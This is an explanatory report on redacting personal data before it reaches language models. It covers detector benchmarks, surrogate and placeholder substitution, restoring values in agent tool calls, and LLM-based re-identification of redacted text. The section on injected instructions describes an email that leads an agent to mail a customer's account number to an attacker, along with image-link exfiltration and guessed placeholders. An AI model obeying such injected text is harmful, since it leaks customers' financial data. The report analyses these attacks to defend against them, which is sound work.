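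### Trading missed data for false alarms

Six settings adjust these scores, for example by favouring the start of a new span or the continuation of the background. Suppose the model gives "Rose" in "Rose called" a 0.4 chance of being a name and a 0.6 chance of being background. By default, the name stays in the prompt. If the company doubles the score for starting a span, the name scores 0.8 and the software removes it. But if the model gave "Rose" in "Rose prices fell" a 0.35 chance of being a name, the doubled score of 0.7 would exceed the 0.65 for background, and the software would remove that word too. Doubling the score therefore raises recall but lowers precision.

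In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) measured recall with each detector set to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one category of personal data. Privacy Filter detected the email address in 99% of the test texts that contained one. For phone numbers, the figure was 95% on one dataset and 87% on another.

Hsu and Berlin of Cisco were testing their own smaller detector, which was about ten times as fast as Privacy Filter and needed a twentieth of the memory. Their detector covers only structured data such as card and passport numbers, so it can't replace Privacy Filter for names and postal addresses. Privacy Filter's median time was 174 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is still short compared with a model call of several seconds.

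### Values with no clue beside them

On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages, Privacy Filter had a token-level precision of 0.940 and recall of 0.980, for an F1 of 0.960. Its F1 was 0.926 when measured on whole spans (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*).

GPT-5.4 also reviewed the spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled. It judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. Not counting those 10,000 spans as errors raised the token F1 to 0.974. The review covered only flagged spans, so it could not find personal data that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed.

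The same researchers then wrote harder tests, and the results were much worse. In one test, a clue to what a value was came before it ("This is my home landline number:"), came after it, or was missing. The table shows recall.

| Type of data | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Name | 0.885 | 0.955 | 0.994 |
| Web or IP address | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.942 |
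| Account number | 0.797 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Secret | 0.361 | 0.416 | 0.708 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.574 | 0.919 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.496 | 0.894 |
| Postal address | 0.214 | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| All | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.863 |

Privacy Filter missed most postal addresses even with a clue in front of them, and de Bourcy and colleagues don't explain why. They also report a recall of 0.863 on the English test with the clue first, but 0.956 elsewhere for what looks like the same test. Counting partly found values differently might explain the gap.

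Business data often lacks such clues. A phone number in a spreadsheet has nothing beside it to identify it, only a column heading that may be hundreds of rows above. Privacy Filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but each of its eight layers passes information at most 128 tokens in either direction. Its label for a value can therefore depend only on text within 1,024 tokens.

In another test, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the gap between the two grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such cases. Even with more of them, the detector would still be unable to connect the two across the longest gaps, because its layers have limited reach.

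Privacy Filter also missed values with unusual formatting. Recall was 0.631 for values split by extra spaces and 0.674 for numbers written out as words, which are common in transcripts of phone calls. When line breaks split a value, as often happens in text extracted from PDFs, recall was 0.812 but precision was only 0.453, partly because Privacy Filter mistook pieces of a broken web address for people's names.

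### Thirty-two benchmarks

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages in August, without adapting it to any of them. A span counted as found only if its start and end matched the label exactly. The table compares Privacy Filter with Presidio on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Privacy Filter: precision | Privacy Filter: recall | Privacy Filter: F1 | Presidio: F1 |
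|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general) | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.431 |
| Nemotron-PII (general) | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.438 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.430 |
| Gretel (financial) | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.388 |
| SPY (medical) | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.273 |
| SPY (legal) | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.285 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six, but it missed half of the personal data in the financial documents. Uppala attributes this to details in running text, such as employers' names, which have no fixed format. The medical score of 0.464 probably understates the model's performance. The SPY texts are synthetic questions to doctors and lawyers, and the labels cover only the person asking, so removing a relative's name counts as a false alarm.

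Names had the lowest average F1 of any type in Uppala's results, at 0.40, compared with 0.78 for email addresses. In OpenAI's own tests, names were among the easiest values to find. Part of the difference comes from the data, since Uppala's average seems to include news and encyclopedia text. Across the five datasets that Uppala reports separately, the average F1 is about 0.57 for names and about 0.52 for postal addresses.

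The worst results also came from this kind of text, with an F1 of 0.038 for Farsi (Arabic script) and 0.027 for Ukrainian (Cyrillic). Both scores are from MultiCoNER, a general collection for testing name recognition, where Uppala scored only people's names. Many people in news and encyclopedias are public figures, whose names Privacy Filter should leave in place, so some of the names counted as misses may have been handled correctly. Scores on this collection were also low for languages in the Latin alphabet, at 0.40 for English and 0.05 for Italian.

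De Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian, measured on sentences that OpenAI had a language model write. A company with Ukrainian customers can't rely on either result, but the low scores are a strong reason to test the model on its own mail first.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Privacy Filter and Presidio on a synthetic benchmark covering 25 languages. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.512 when any overlap with the right span counted and 0.171 when the boundaries had to match, because it often marked too much or too little of the right text. Marking too little can leave a house number or half a surname in the prompt. Presidio scored 0.195 and 0.145 on the same two measures. On the most sensitive data, such as health and religion, Presidio found 7% and Privacy Filter found 57%. Privacy Filter caught most of that through its broad label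 for account numbers, and it has no category for a person's religion.

All these scores also depend on whether the labels are right. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel a dataset from AI4Privacy, which also made PII-Masking-300k, using detailed written definitions. In five categories, including passport and tax numbers, the relabelling removed 59% to 86% of the labelled examples, mostly because nothing in the text showed what the value was. One sentence asked someone not to forget their "YV9022888", which the dataset had labelled a passport number. Two other models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of disputed cases, so either label could be reasonable in many of them.

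### When the right answer depends on context

A phone number needs protection in a patient's file but not in a public directory. Under *contextual integrity*, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, sharing information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Whether to redact a value then depends on who holds it, why, and who will receive it, as well as on its type.

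Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, applied this theory to 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones, such as tax forms, leases and discharge summaries. They labelled each sensitive passage by hand as either mandatory, if it should go in any setting, or contextual, if the decision depends on facts that the document doesn't supply. Their measure, the R-Score, is

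R = mandatory items covered ÷ (mandatory items + penalties for contextual items + penalties for false alarms).

A detector may redact a contextual item or leave it alone without penalty, but redacting only half of one adds 0.5 to the denominator of the detector's score. In a document with ten mandatory items, a detector that covers eight of them, redacts half of a contextual item and removes one harmless word scores 8 ÷ (10 + 0.5 + 1), or about 0.70.

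Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on average, the highest score among the small models that label text. Large general models, which edited each document with their own file tools, averaged 0.71. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also compared the models with people on 48 of the documents. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, people 0.77 and Privacy Filter 0.64. On the worst fifth of these documents, Privacy Filter scored 0.36 or less. The human score comes from a majority vote among American graduates with no special training in redaction, so it doesn't measure how well a privacy officer would do.

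The large models score better, but a company that sends a document to GPT-5.4 for redaction has already sent the personal data to a provider. It could instead run a large open-weight model such as Qwen3.5 on its own machines. Qwen3.5 scored 0.80 on the same documents, but it has about 400 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for Privacy Filter.

The 85 participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual items, and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. The paper's abstract presents the 47.7% as agreement with the labels, but the labels allow either choice for contextual items, so it is better read as an almost even split. Some participants removed nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. Training a better detector can't settle a question that divides people like this. A company has to decide, for instance, whether a supplier's direct phone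 line counts as private, and then make the detector follow that decision.

### One document in three

A recall of 98% sounds close to complete, but a document usually contains several identifiers, and one miss is enough for a leak. If a detector finds each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, the probability that it misses at least one of *n* is

1 − *r*ⁿ.

With *r* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so about one document in three still contains personal data the redactor should have removed.

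| Recall | 3 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 100 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.3% | 36% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 98% | 6% | 33% | 87% |
| 99% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

The first row uses Privacy Filter's overall recall when a clue comes before the value. If each document contains 20 identifiers, a detector would need a recall of about 99.95%, or one miss in 2,000, to limit leaks to one document in 100.

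Popular benchmarks hide this problem because their texts are short. The median sample has three labelled items in AI4Privacy and seven in Nemotron-PII, compared with 108 in the RedactionBench documents, though that count includes contextual items and fragments of longer items. The 98% for Privacy Filter is also measured per token, so an address with one of its five tokens missed counts as 80% found, even though part of it has leaked.

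Real errors cluster in certain documents, so fewer documents have a leak than if errors were independent. Suppose nine documents in ten are easy, with a recall of 99.9%, and the rest are hard, with a recall of 81%, perhaps because they are scans or in another language. Average recall is still 98%, but only about 12% of the documents leak anything. The detector still misses 400 identifiers in 1,000 documents, but most of them are in the 100 hard documents. A company that can recognise those documents in advance could send them to a person instead.

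A second detector also helps if it makes different mistakes. If it misses 10% of identifiers, independently of the first, 0.2% get past both, and the share of 20-identifier documents with a leak falls from 33% to about 4%. The known-person rule is a good candidate because it doesn't rely on context. But detectors share some weaknesses, and a phone number written out in words may get past all of them. Each extra detector also adds false alarms.

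The harm from a leak depends on what the detector missed. A missed first name may be harmless, but a missed passport number is not. Even if the detector finds every identifier, a reader may be able to identify someone from the remaining text.

### The cost of removing too much

*ASIRF* (2026), which describes a competing redaction system, treats a missed value as a severe compliance failure and a false alarm as a mild one. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that both errors can be harmful in fields such as medicine and law, because excess redaction can remove facts that a reader needs.

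For example, the sample email in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter confirms a product launch on 18 September 2026 and gives the project's file number. The redacted version replaces the launch date with [PRIVATE_DATE] and the file number with [ACCOUNT_NUMBER], though neither identifies a private person. An assistant that received this version could not tell an employee when the launch is or which file to open. Without numbered placeholders, it also could not tell the sender from the recipient.

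On the SPY medical texts, Privacy Filter had a precision of 0.324 and a recall of 0.818, so for every 100 labelled items it removed 82 and about 170 other passages. Some of those other passages named other people and arguably should have been removed. The rest could include details the model needed for its answer, such as a date or a place. Employees who get poor answers may paste the original text into a chatbot with no redactor, which would be worse for privacy than a few missed names.

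Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a company's own labelled examples, can reduce both kinds of error. When De Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SPY, token F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.879 with 1% of the training data and to 0.962 with 10%. With 10%, precision rose from 0.414 to 0.963 and recall from 0.795 to 0.960. The larger gain in precision suggests that the model mainly learned SPY's rule of labelling only the person asking the question. The scores may be slightly too high, because they come from whichever of many passes through the training data did best on the validation set.

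XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, gained much less from the same kind of data. Uppala fine-tuned it on 3,592 examples from the SPY medical texts, and its F1 was only 0.477. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because Uppala scored spans instead of tokens and did not fine-tune Privacy Filter. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a few hundred examples will be enough.

The company also has to write its definition of private data before anyone can label those examples. Privacy Filter doesn't accept new rules at run time, so if the company later decides that suppliers' phone numbers are private, it has to label new examples and retrain the model.

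## Sending substitutes and restoring the real values

A company that detects every name and address must still decide what to replace them with. Deleting the values is simplest, but a model often needs information about who did something, where and when. Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, ran Presidio on a question about whether Russians and Siberians fled north when the Mongols invaded. Presidio replaced the peoples and the place with type labels, which made the question unanswerable. It also misclassified part of a programming command as a web address, which broke the code.

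Many systems therefore send a substitute for each value and keep a private table, or *mapping*, to restore the real value later.

### One ticket, three replacements

Suppose a heating company's assistant receives this support ticket, and the company promises free repairs within 30 days of installation.

| Version | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Nadia Rahman of Leeds says the boiler that Paul Denny installed on 3 March failed on 20 March. |
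| Placeholders | [PERSON_1] of [PLACE_1] says the boiler that [PERSON_2] installed on [DATE_1] failed on [DATE_2]. |
| Surrogates | Helen Ortiz of Exeter says the boiler that Mark Lowe installed on 11 June failed on 2 August. |
| Broader terms | A customer in northern England says the boiler that an engineer installed in March failed less than three weeks later. |

The placeholders keep the customer and the engineer apart, but the model can't tell whether the 30 days have passed.

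A *surrogate* is a realistic invented value. The surrogate version reads naturally but is the most dangerous of the three, because the software invented the two dates separately. They are 52 days apart instead of 17, so the model would refuse a repair that the customer is owed, and the software would then restore the real dates in the refusal letter. Moving both real dates by the same number of days would avoid this.

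Broader terms such as "a customer" keep the one fact that matters, but something has to identify that fact first, and software can't easily turn "a customer" back into "Nadia Rahman".

Invented amounts of money cause the same trouble as invented dates. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank balance of $1,234 and a rent of $1,000, which the software changes to $1,500 and $980. The model subtracts the rent from the balance and answers $520. The mapping has no entry for $520, so the software can't convert it to the correct $234. If the software sends placeholders instead, the model can't subtract them, so it has to call a calculator tool, which receives the real numbers.

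Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 86% of school maths problems correctly when placeholders hid the numbers. When the numbers were altered instead, it solved at most about 3% correctly, or 62% to 70% if the software also ran each calculation on the real numbers. A company could reasonably use surrogates for names and placeholders for amounts.

### How SurrogateShield works

SurrogateShield (Jathanna, 2026) runs on the user's own device and replaces personal data with surrogates before a query leaves it.

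The system runs three detectors in turn, and each hides what it has found from the next. The first uses patterns and checksums, some of which need a nearby keyword. For example, it detects a driver's licence number only within 60 characters of a word such as "license". The second is spaCy's name recogniser. The third, a small language model, checks uncertain cases and looks for anything the others missed. A final rule leaves place names unchanged when they are only the topic of a question. "Wyoming" stays in a question about Wyoming's tax benefits, but not in "Revanth lives in Wyoming".

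A library called Faker then generates a fake value of the same type. Fake card numbers pass the checksum test, and no two people in a session get the same fake name. Faker tends to generate Western names and US addresses, so a substitute can look out of place in texts about other regions.

The software encrypts the mapping for each conversation with a key derived from a secret on the device. Jathanna says this protects the mapping if the device is lost. However, the secret is in a file on the same device, so a thief who could read the whole disk would have both the secret and the encrypted mapping.

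When the model replies, the software restores the real values in three passes. It first looks for exact matches, starting with the longest. It then looks for parts of any names it has not yet found, such as a first name alone, and finally for close misspellings. It limits the second pass to names still missing because searching for every "Ashley" could replace the "Ashley" in "Ashley County" with a customer's first name.

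SurrogateShield also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the provider. If it kept only one, the real values restored in a reply would reach the provider with the user's next message.

### Questions that need a real place

Someone who asks which pharmacies are open near home needs an answer about the right neighbourhood. SurrogateShield uses 15 patterns to recognise such questions, and changes only the house number in the address, moving it up or down by 2 to 8. This keeps the answer useful but hides little, since anyone who knows the rule can narrow the address to 14 numbers on one street.

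If the question mentions a sensitive subject, such as HIV, immigration or domestic violence, the software replaces the whole location. That protects the user better, but someone looking for a nearby shelter would get a list for another town. When the software restores the real values in the reply, it could put the user's real address beside that list.

Substitute values can also cause errors in ordinary requests. In Jathanna's worked example, a tenant in Tempe, Arizona, asks for a letter ending a tenancy, and the software sends the provider a substitute address in Washington state. A model that tailored the letter to local law would apply Washington law, and the software would then put the Arizona address back in the letter. The software also fails to detect the landlord's name, Mr. Thompson, which goes to the provider unchanged.

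### Answer quality and resistance to guessing

Jathanna tested SurrogateShield on 1,124 queries written by Claude Sonnet. On the 11 types of data that both SurrogateShield and Presidio cover, SurrogateShield's F1 was 98.7% and Presidio's was 89.1%. SurrogateShield's score is probably too high, because Jathanna chose some of its detection thresholds using the same queries.

To estimate usefulness, Jathanna compared each altered query with the original using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. SurrogateShield's queries scored 94.9% and Presidio's 81.6%. BERTScore does not measure the model's answers here, which Jathanna leaves to a future study. A surrogate scores well because it resembles the original, so the boiler ticket with the wrong dates would probably score well too.

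In another test, Claude Haiku tried to work out the original values from 100 altered queries. It recovered none of 196 values replaced by surrogates and three of 196 replaced by Presidio's placeholders, two of them places. Jathanna argues that a placeholder shows an attacker where to look. That is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally strong, all three recoveries would come from Presidio's placeholders about one time in eight.

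A larger test found a smaller advantage for invented values. In *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), an attacker tried to pick the right value from four of the same kind, and succeeded 79.0% of the time with Presidio's placeholders and 75.1% with invented values. Using placeholders with a better detector cut the rate to 65.3%. That detector left the value readable in 15.2% of the texts, compared with 46.4% for Presidio. A company worried about what the provider can learn should therefore probably improve its detector before changing its substitutes.

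### Rewriting specifics as broader terms

Grötzner and Tippe built a gateway in which a language model rewrites the prompt following a written codebook based on EU data protection law and German trade secrets law. The model first removes sensitive details the request doesn't need. It then replaces direct identifiers with consistent fictional ones and specific facts with broader ones, so the University of Oxford becomes "a leading UK university". If it estimates that fewer than five people would still fit the description, it deletes the detail.

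On 127 prompts, the gateway removed 90% of the trade secrets that only the context revealed. Presidio removed 3%, which is unsurprising because it looks for personal data. The gateway removed 100% of the personal data that identifies someone directly, and Presidio removed 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both rewrote the prompts and helped to judge what remained, but a human expert also labelled every prompt.

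Human reviewers then compared the answers to the original prompts with the answers to the altered ones. They recorded a severe loss when the alteration led to a generic answer, an invented answer or a refusal.

| Prompts | Number | Severe loss with the gateway | Severe loss with Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 75 | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| Invented, dense with personal data | 25 | 28.0% | 16.0% |
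| Long and difficult, such as career advice | 27 | 14.8% | 40.7% |

The gateway did much better on long personal stories, where the general situation matters more than the names. It did worse on the dense prompts, although the difference is only three prompts. In one, a user reported error ACT_005 in a program called PhotoMaster Pro X. The gateway changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" but kept the error code, which means nothing without the right program. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that strong privacy and a useful answer are incompatible in such cases. They suggest asking the user before replacing a detail like this.

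The gateway is also slow, averaging 14 seconds per prompt compared with 0.03 for Presidio. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of a model that a company would run itself, since sending the original text to Google would expose the data the gateway is meant to protect. The small local models tested, with up to 12 billion parameters, could not do the job, though newer ones may do better.

### Restoring values in tool calls

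When an assistant only writes text, the gateway can restore the real values after the response is complete. But if an agent is paying a bill or updating a customer's address, the gateway has to replace the placeholder in the tool call before the tool runs, because a payment system can't use [ACCOUNT_1].

In PAAC, a cloud model plans the task using placeholders. Software on the company's side restores the real values and runs the tool, and a small local model summarises the result. The software then replaces personal data in the summary before the cloud model reads it.

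Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on simulated customer service for an online shop. It completed 89.8% of tasks with no protection and 58.5% under a strict policy that hid names, emails, dates and products. Gemini 3 Flash, working alone with pattern-based placeholders, fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. Under the strict policy, 16% of the private items still reached the cloud model with PAAC, compared with 52% with the patterns. Restoring values helped the agent act, but hiding so much still reduced the number of tasks PAAC completed by about a third.

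The form of the substitute matters even more for agents that work with files and commands. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested 200 such tasks on four models. With generic labels that hid a value's structure, each model completed only 2.5% of them. A typed placeholder with a code raised this to 20.5% to 38.5%. SlotGuard keeps the useful parts of a file path, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. It replaces passwords and keys with fake ones in the same format, because a model may treat a label such as API_KEY as a missing key. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks, close to their results with no protection. The tasks were synthetic, and the provider can still tell from the path that the company has a sensitive legal document.

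### When an injected instruction causes the call

An agent can't leak a value it never received, but restoring values in tool calls can remove that protection.

Suppose the heating company's agent has read a ticket in which [ACCOUNT_1] stands for Nadia Rahman's bank account number. It then reads an outsider's email containing an instruction to send the customer's account details to a certain address. If the model obeys, it writes an email to the attacker with [ACCOUNT_1] in the body. The gateway replaces the placeholder with the real account number before the email goes out, so the attacker gets a number that neither the model nor its provider ever received. If the gateway did not restore real values, the attacker would get only a useless placeholder.

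There seems to be no published test of this attack, so it is an inference from how the systems work. Xia and Park do say that SlotGuard can't stop "prompt-injection-driven exfiltration". Their software checks that a placeholder exists in the session, has the right type and stays within its permitted scope, and it rejected all 64 invalid requests they made up. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar checks that leave altered or invented placeholders in text replies unrestored. Neither set of checks would stop this attack, because the placeholder is genuine and only the recipient is wrong.

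Yuan and colleagues note that if injected text corrupts the local model, values from the user's first message would stay masked. The values would be hidden from the cloud model, but the mapping that masks them would also restore them in a tool call.

The attacker may not need a tool call. If the gateway restores every placeholder in a reply, it would also restore one inside an image address, and the browser would send the real value to the attacker's server, as in EchoLeak. The attacker may not even need the model to obey an instruction, because numbered placeholders are easy to guess. An outsider could write "[ACCOUNT_1]" in an email and hope that the assistant quotes it. A random code in each placeholder would prevent such guesses, and SlotGuard's identifiers already depend on a secret key.

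Restoration does make one kind of theft harder. If an agent spells out a customer's name letter by letter, as Claude did in Paul's attack, it spells the surrogate. The gateway wouldn't match the separate letters to the surrogate and restore the real name, so the attacker would learn only an invented name.

### Restoring only for approved destinations

To prevent the theft, the gateway can restore a value only in calls to destinations approved for that value. For example, it might restore Nadia Rahman's account number only in calls to the payment system. In any other call, it would leave the placeholder in place or ask an employee. The rule works however the injection is worded, and an attacker who gets past the model receives only the placeholder.

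The destination in a call may itself be a placeholder, so the gateway has to apply the rule to the real address behind it. If the model sees only [EMAIL_2], it can't tell that the address belongs to a stranger, and neither can an employee asked to approve the call in that form. The approval screen should therefore show the real values. A check on where the address came from, like CaMeL's, would also help if an outsider supplied the address.

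Like other allow lists, the rule does not stop an approved service from passing data on. A payment system that sends a receipt to any address in the request could reveal part of the account number. The company also has to check outgoing text after the gateway restores the values, since a filter that runs earlier would find only placeholders.

### Keeping the same substitute throughout a session

An agent may mention a customer in its first step and again in its thirtieth. *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through*, on tianpan.co, describes an agent that must check whether the email address Sarah logged in with matches the one on her billing record. Each address needs a single token, as each person in a résumé does, but here the token has to last for the whole session. If the software issues a new random token at each step, the agent will see the same address as two different ones.

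Surrogates need the same consistency. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) requires every mention of John Smith to become the same invented person.

The software also has to recognise a value that appears in pieces. Xia and Park planted 852 passwords and keys in 200 sessions and split 200 of these secrets into parts. Replacing each value separately left all the split ones recoverable, but none leaked when SlotGuard linked the parts across the session.

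Consistency depends on keeping the mapping. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) holds it only in memory, so it can't restore the real values in a reply if the program crashes. SurrogateShield saves the mapping to disk, where it survives a crash but becomes another file of personal data to protect. Keeping one mapping for months would let an agent recognise a returning customer, but it would also let the provider link that customer's requests over that time. SlotGuard uses a new key for each session, which makes the requests harder to link.

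### Testing what the company will deploy

Companies often test an agent on original records and add redaction later, so the test measures a different system from the one employees use. On Yuan and colleagues' simulated airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 88.7% of the time on unprotected text and 64.0% when pattern-based software hid names, emails and dates.

Sorting tickets by topic may not reveal the effect of redaction, because the topic rarely depends on a name. A better test includes questions about whether two records concern the same person, which of two events came first and how far apart they were. Running each task with and without redaction shows how much redaction worsens the results, and the failures show which values to replace differently.

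Injection tests also need to run through the whole gateway, including restoration. If restoration is off, the attacker's inbox will contain "[ACCOUNT_1]" and testers will record a failed attack, although the deployed system would have sent the real account number.

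## Identifying people from redacted text

A ticket can still identify the customer after a redactor removes every name, phone number and account number. Names and phone numbers are *direct identifiers*, which can each point to one person on their own. *Indirect identifiers*, such as a job title, a town or a date, each fit many people, but a combination of them may fit only one.

### How clues shrink a population

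Suppose the heating company's redactor turns a ticket into "[PERSON_1], a vet in Thornby, says the boiler installed in March has failed." Thornby is an invented town of 30,000 people. If one person in 2,000 is a vet and boilers last about 15 years, so that one home in 180 gets a new one in any given month, the population shrinks like this:

| What the reader knows | People expected to fit |
|---|---|
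| Lives in the UK | 69,000,000 |
| Lives in Thornby | 30,000 |
| Is a vet | 15 |
| Had a boiler installed in March | 0.08 |

The last figure means a randomly chosen town of this size would usually have no such vet. Since the ticket shows Thornby has one, the chance that none of the other 14 vets also fits the description is about 92%. Multiplying the shares assumes the clues are unrelated, which fails if two of the vets live together.

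Some readers can use more of the clues than others. Anyone can find the town's vets on their practices' websites, but few people outside the heating company know who got a boiler in March, so a stranger would probably get no further than 15 names.

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth uniquely identify about 87% of Americans. There are about 58,400 combinations of sex and date of birth (2 × 365 × 80 years), so most people in a ZIP code with 7,000 residents share their combination with no one else there.

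Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, used US census data to measure the risk of identification that remains after redaction. They generated conversations about invented people with realistic combinations of traits, ran redaction tools on them and had GPT-4.1 infer personal details from the redacted text. They counted a person as identified if a direct identifier survived or if fewer than five people in the country were likely to share the inferred traits. After redaction with Presidio, people could still be identified from 41% of the texts that stated the details in a standard form and 77% of those that used slang or odd formatting. When the texts contained only indirect identifiers, the rate rose to 60% as the number of these identifiers increased from three to nine.

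Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people whose traits were nearly unique, so these rates are useful for comparing tools but not for estimating how many of a company's customers are exposed.

### From guessing traits to finding names

Text can reveal a trait without stating it. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. This is called *attribute inference*, and it describes a person without naming them.

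Finding the name means matching the description to somebody. Older attacks could do this only with structured data. The best known matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public ratings on the film site IMDb. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, do it with raw text, in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads what an account has posted and summarises the clues, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
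2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding and finds the nearest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the nearest 15 to 100 candidates with the target and picks one, or in some versions none.
4. **Calibrate.** The attack ranks its matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold.

Here, recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attack identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right.

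The researchers needed cases where they already knew the correct match. For one test, they used accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. For the others, they split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves.

| Test | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
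|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third |
| Film opinions in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |

A version of the Netflix attack reached only 0.1% on the LinkedIn test. The 45.1% figure may be too high, since a passage in the same paper about larger candidate pools gives 33.0% for what looks like the same test. At 90% precision, recall was 54.2%.

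The film test was harder because the attack could use only opinions about films, but recall at 90% precision still rose from 3.1% for users who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more. Customers are therefore easier to identify the more often they write.

The researchers also gave an agent web access instead of a fixed list of candidates. Of 36 Reddit users from a careers forum, it named nine correctly and one wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. They estimated that an attack costs $1 to $4 per profile.

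### When the person may not be in the pool

In the tests in the table, every target had a match among the candidates. Someone holding a redacted ticket usually doesn't know whether the customer appears anywhere they can search, and this lowers precision. Lermen and colleagues express it as

precision = π*T* ÷ (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*U*).

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among targets with a match, *T* is the share the attack names correctly and *F* is the share it names wrongly. Among targets without a match, *U* is the share for whom it names somebody.

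Suppose *T* is 50%, *F* is 2% and *U* is 1%. If every target has a match, precision is 96%. If only one target in 100 has a match, precision falls to 33%, because most of the people the attacker names are now the wrong ones. To raise precision, the attacker has to set a stricter threshold and name fewer people.

The researchers estimate that a strict threshold would still name 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is too optimistic to rely on because it would require a *U* of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 targets without a match. Even if none of those were falsely named, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. They acknowledge that the measure varies a lot when matches are this rare.

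They also acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly may reveal more than people who want to stay anonymous.

### Redacted interviews

Anthropic has published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) ran Presidio on 53 of these interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. Agents with web search still identified 26 to 40 of the 53, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the risky details instead, much as Grötzner and Tippe's gateway does, the agents identified zero to seven of them.

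Real interviews lack confirmed identities to check a model's guesses against, so some of the same researchers generated 822 synthetic interviews for *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Each drew on public web pages about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. The researchers then tested Presidio on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified the person. The average success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. The identifying detail lay in ordinary phrases, such as a role described alongside a project and a time span.

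Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones lowered average success to 34.2%. Some models treated false details that contradicted the rest of the text as transcription errors, so a few false details in an otherwise accurate ticket may not mislead an attacker.

Both studies tested redaction on people whom an agent could already identify, so the results show how little Presidio protects those people, but not how common such people are. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real interviews, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed others, but 3.4% is probably a better guide than 85.3% to how often people can be identified from ordinary professional conversation.

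### Did the models already know the answers?

Ochs and Habernal argue that researchers have largely overestimated the success of attacks on redacted text (*The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, *Computational Linguistics*, 2026). They examine earlier attacks, not the one by Lermen and colleagues, and find that the attacker often already had the answer.

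In one study, GPT-3 recognised 59% of celebrities from redacted biographies, but it had trained on Wikipedia's articles about them. In another, GPT-4 named five of seven people in redacted Swiss court rulings after the researchers had given it news articles containing the names. In a third, GPT-2 models trained on the original documents recovered up to 18% of the masked names, while models trained on the redacted copies recovered none.

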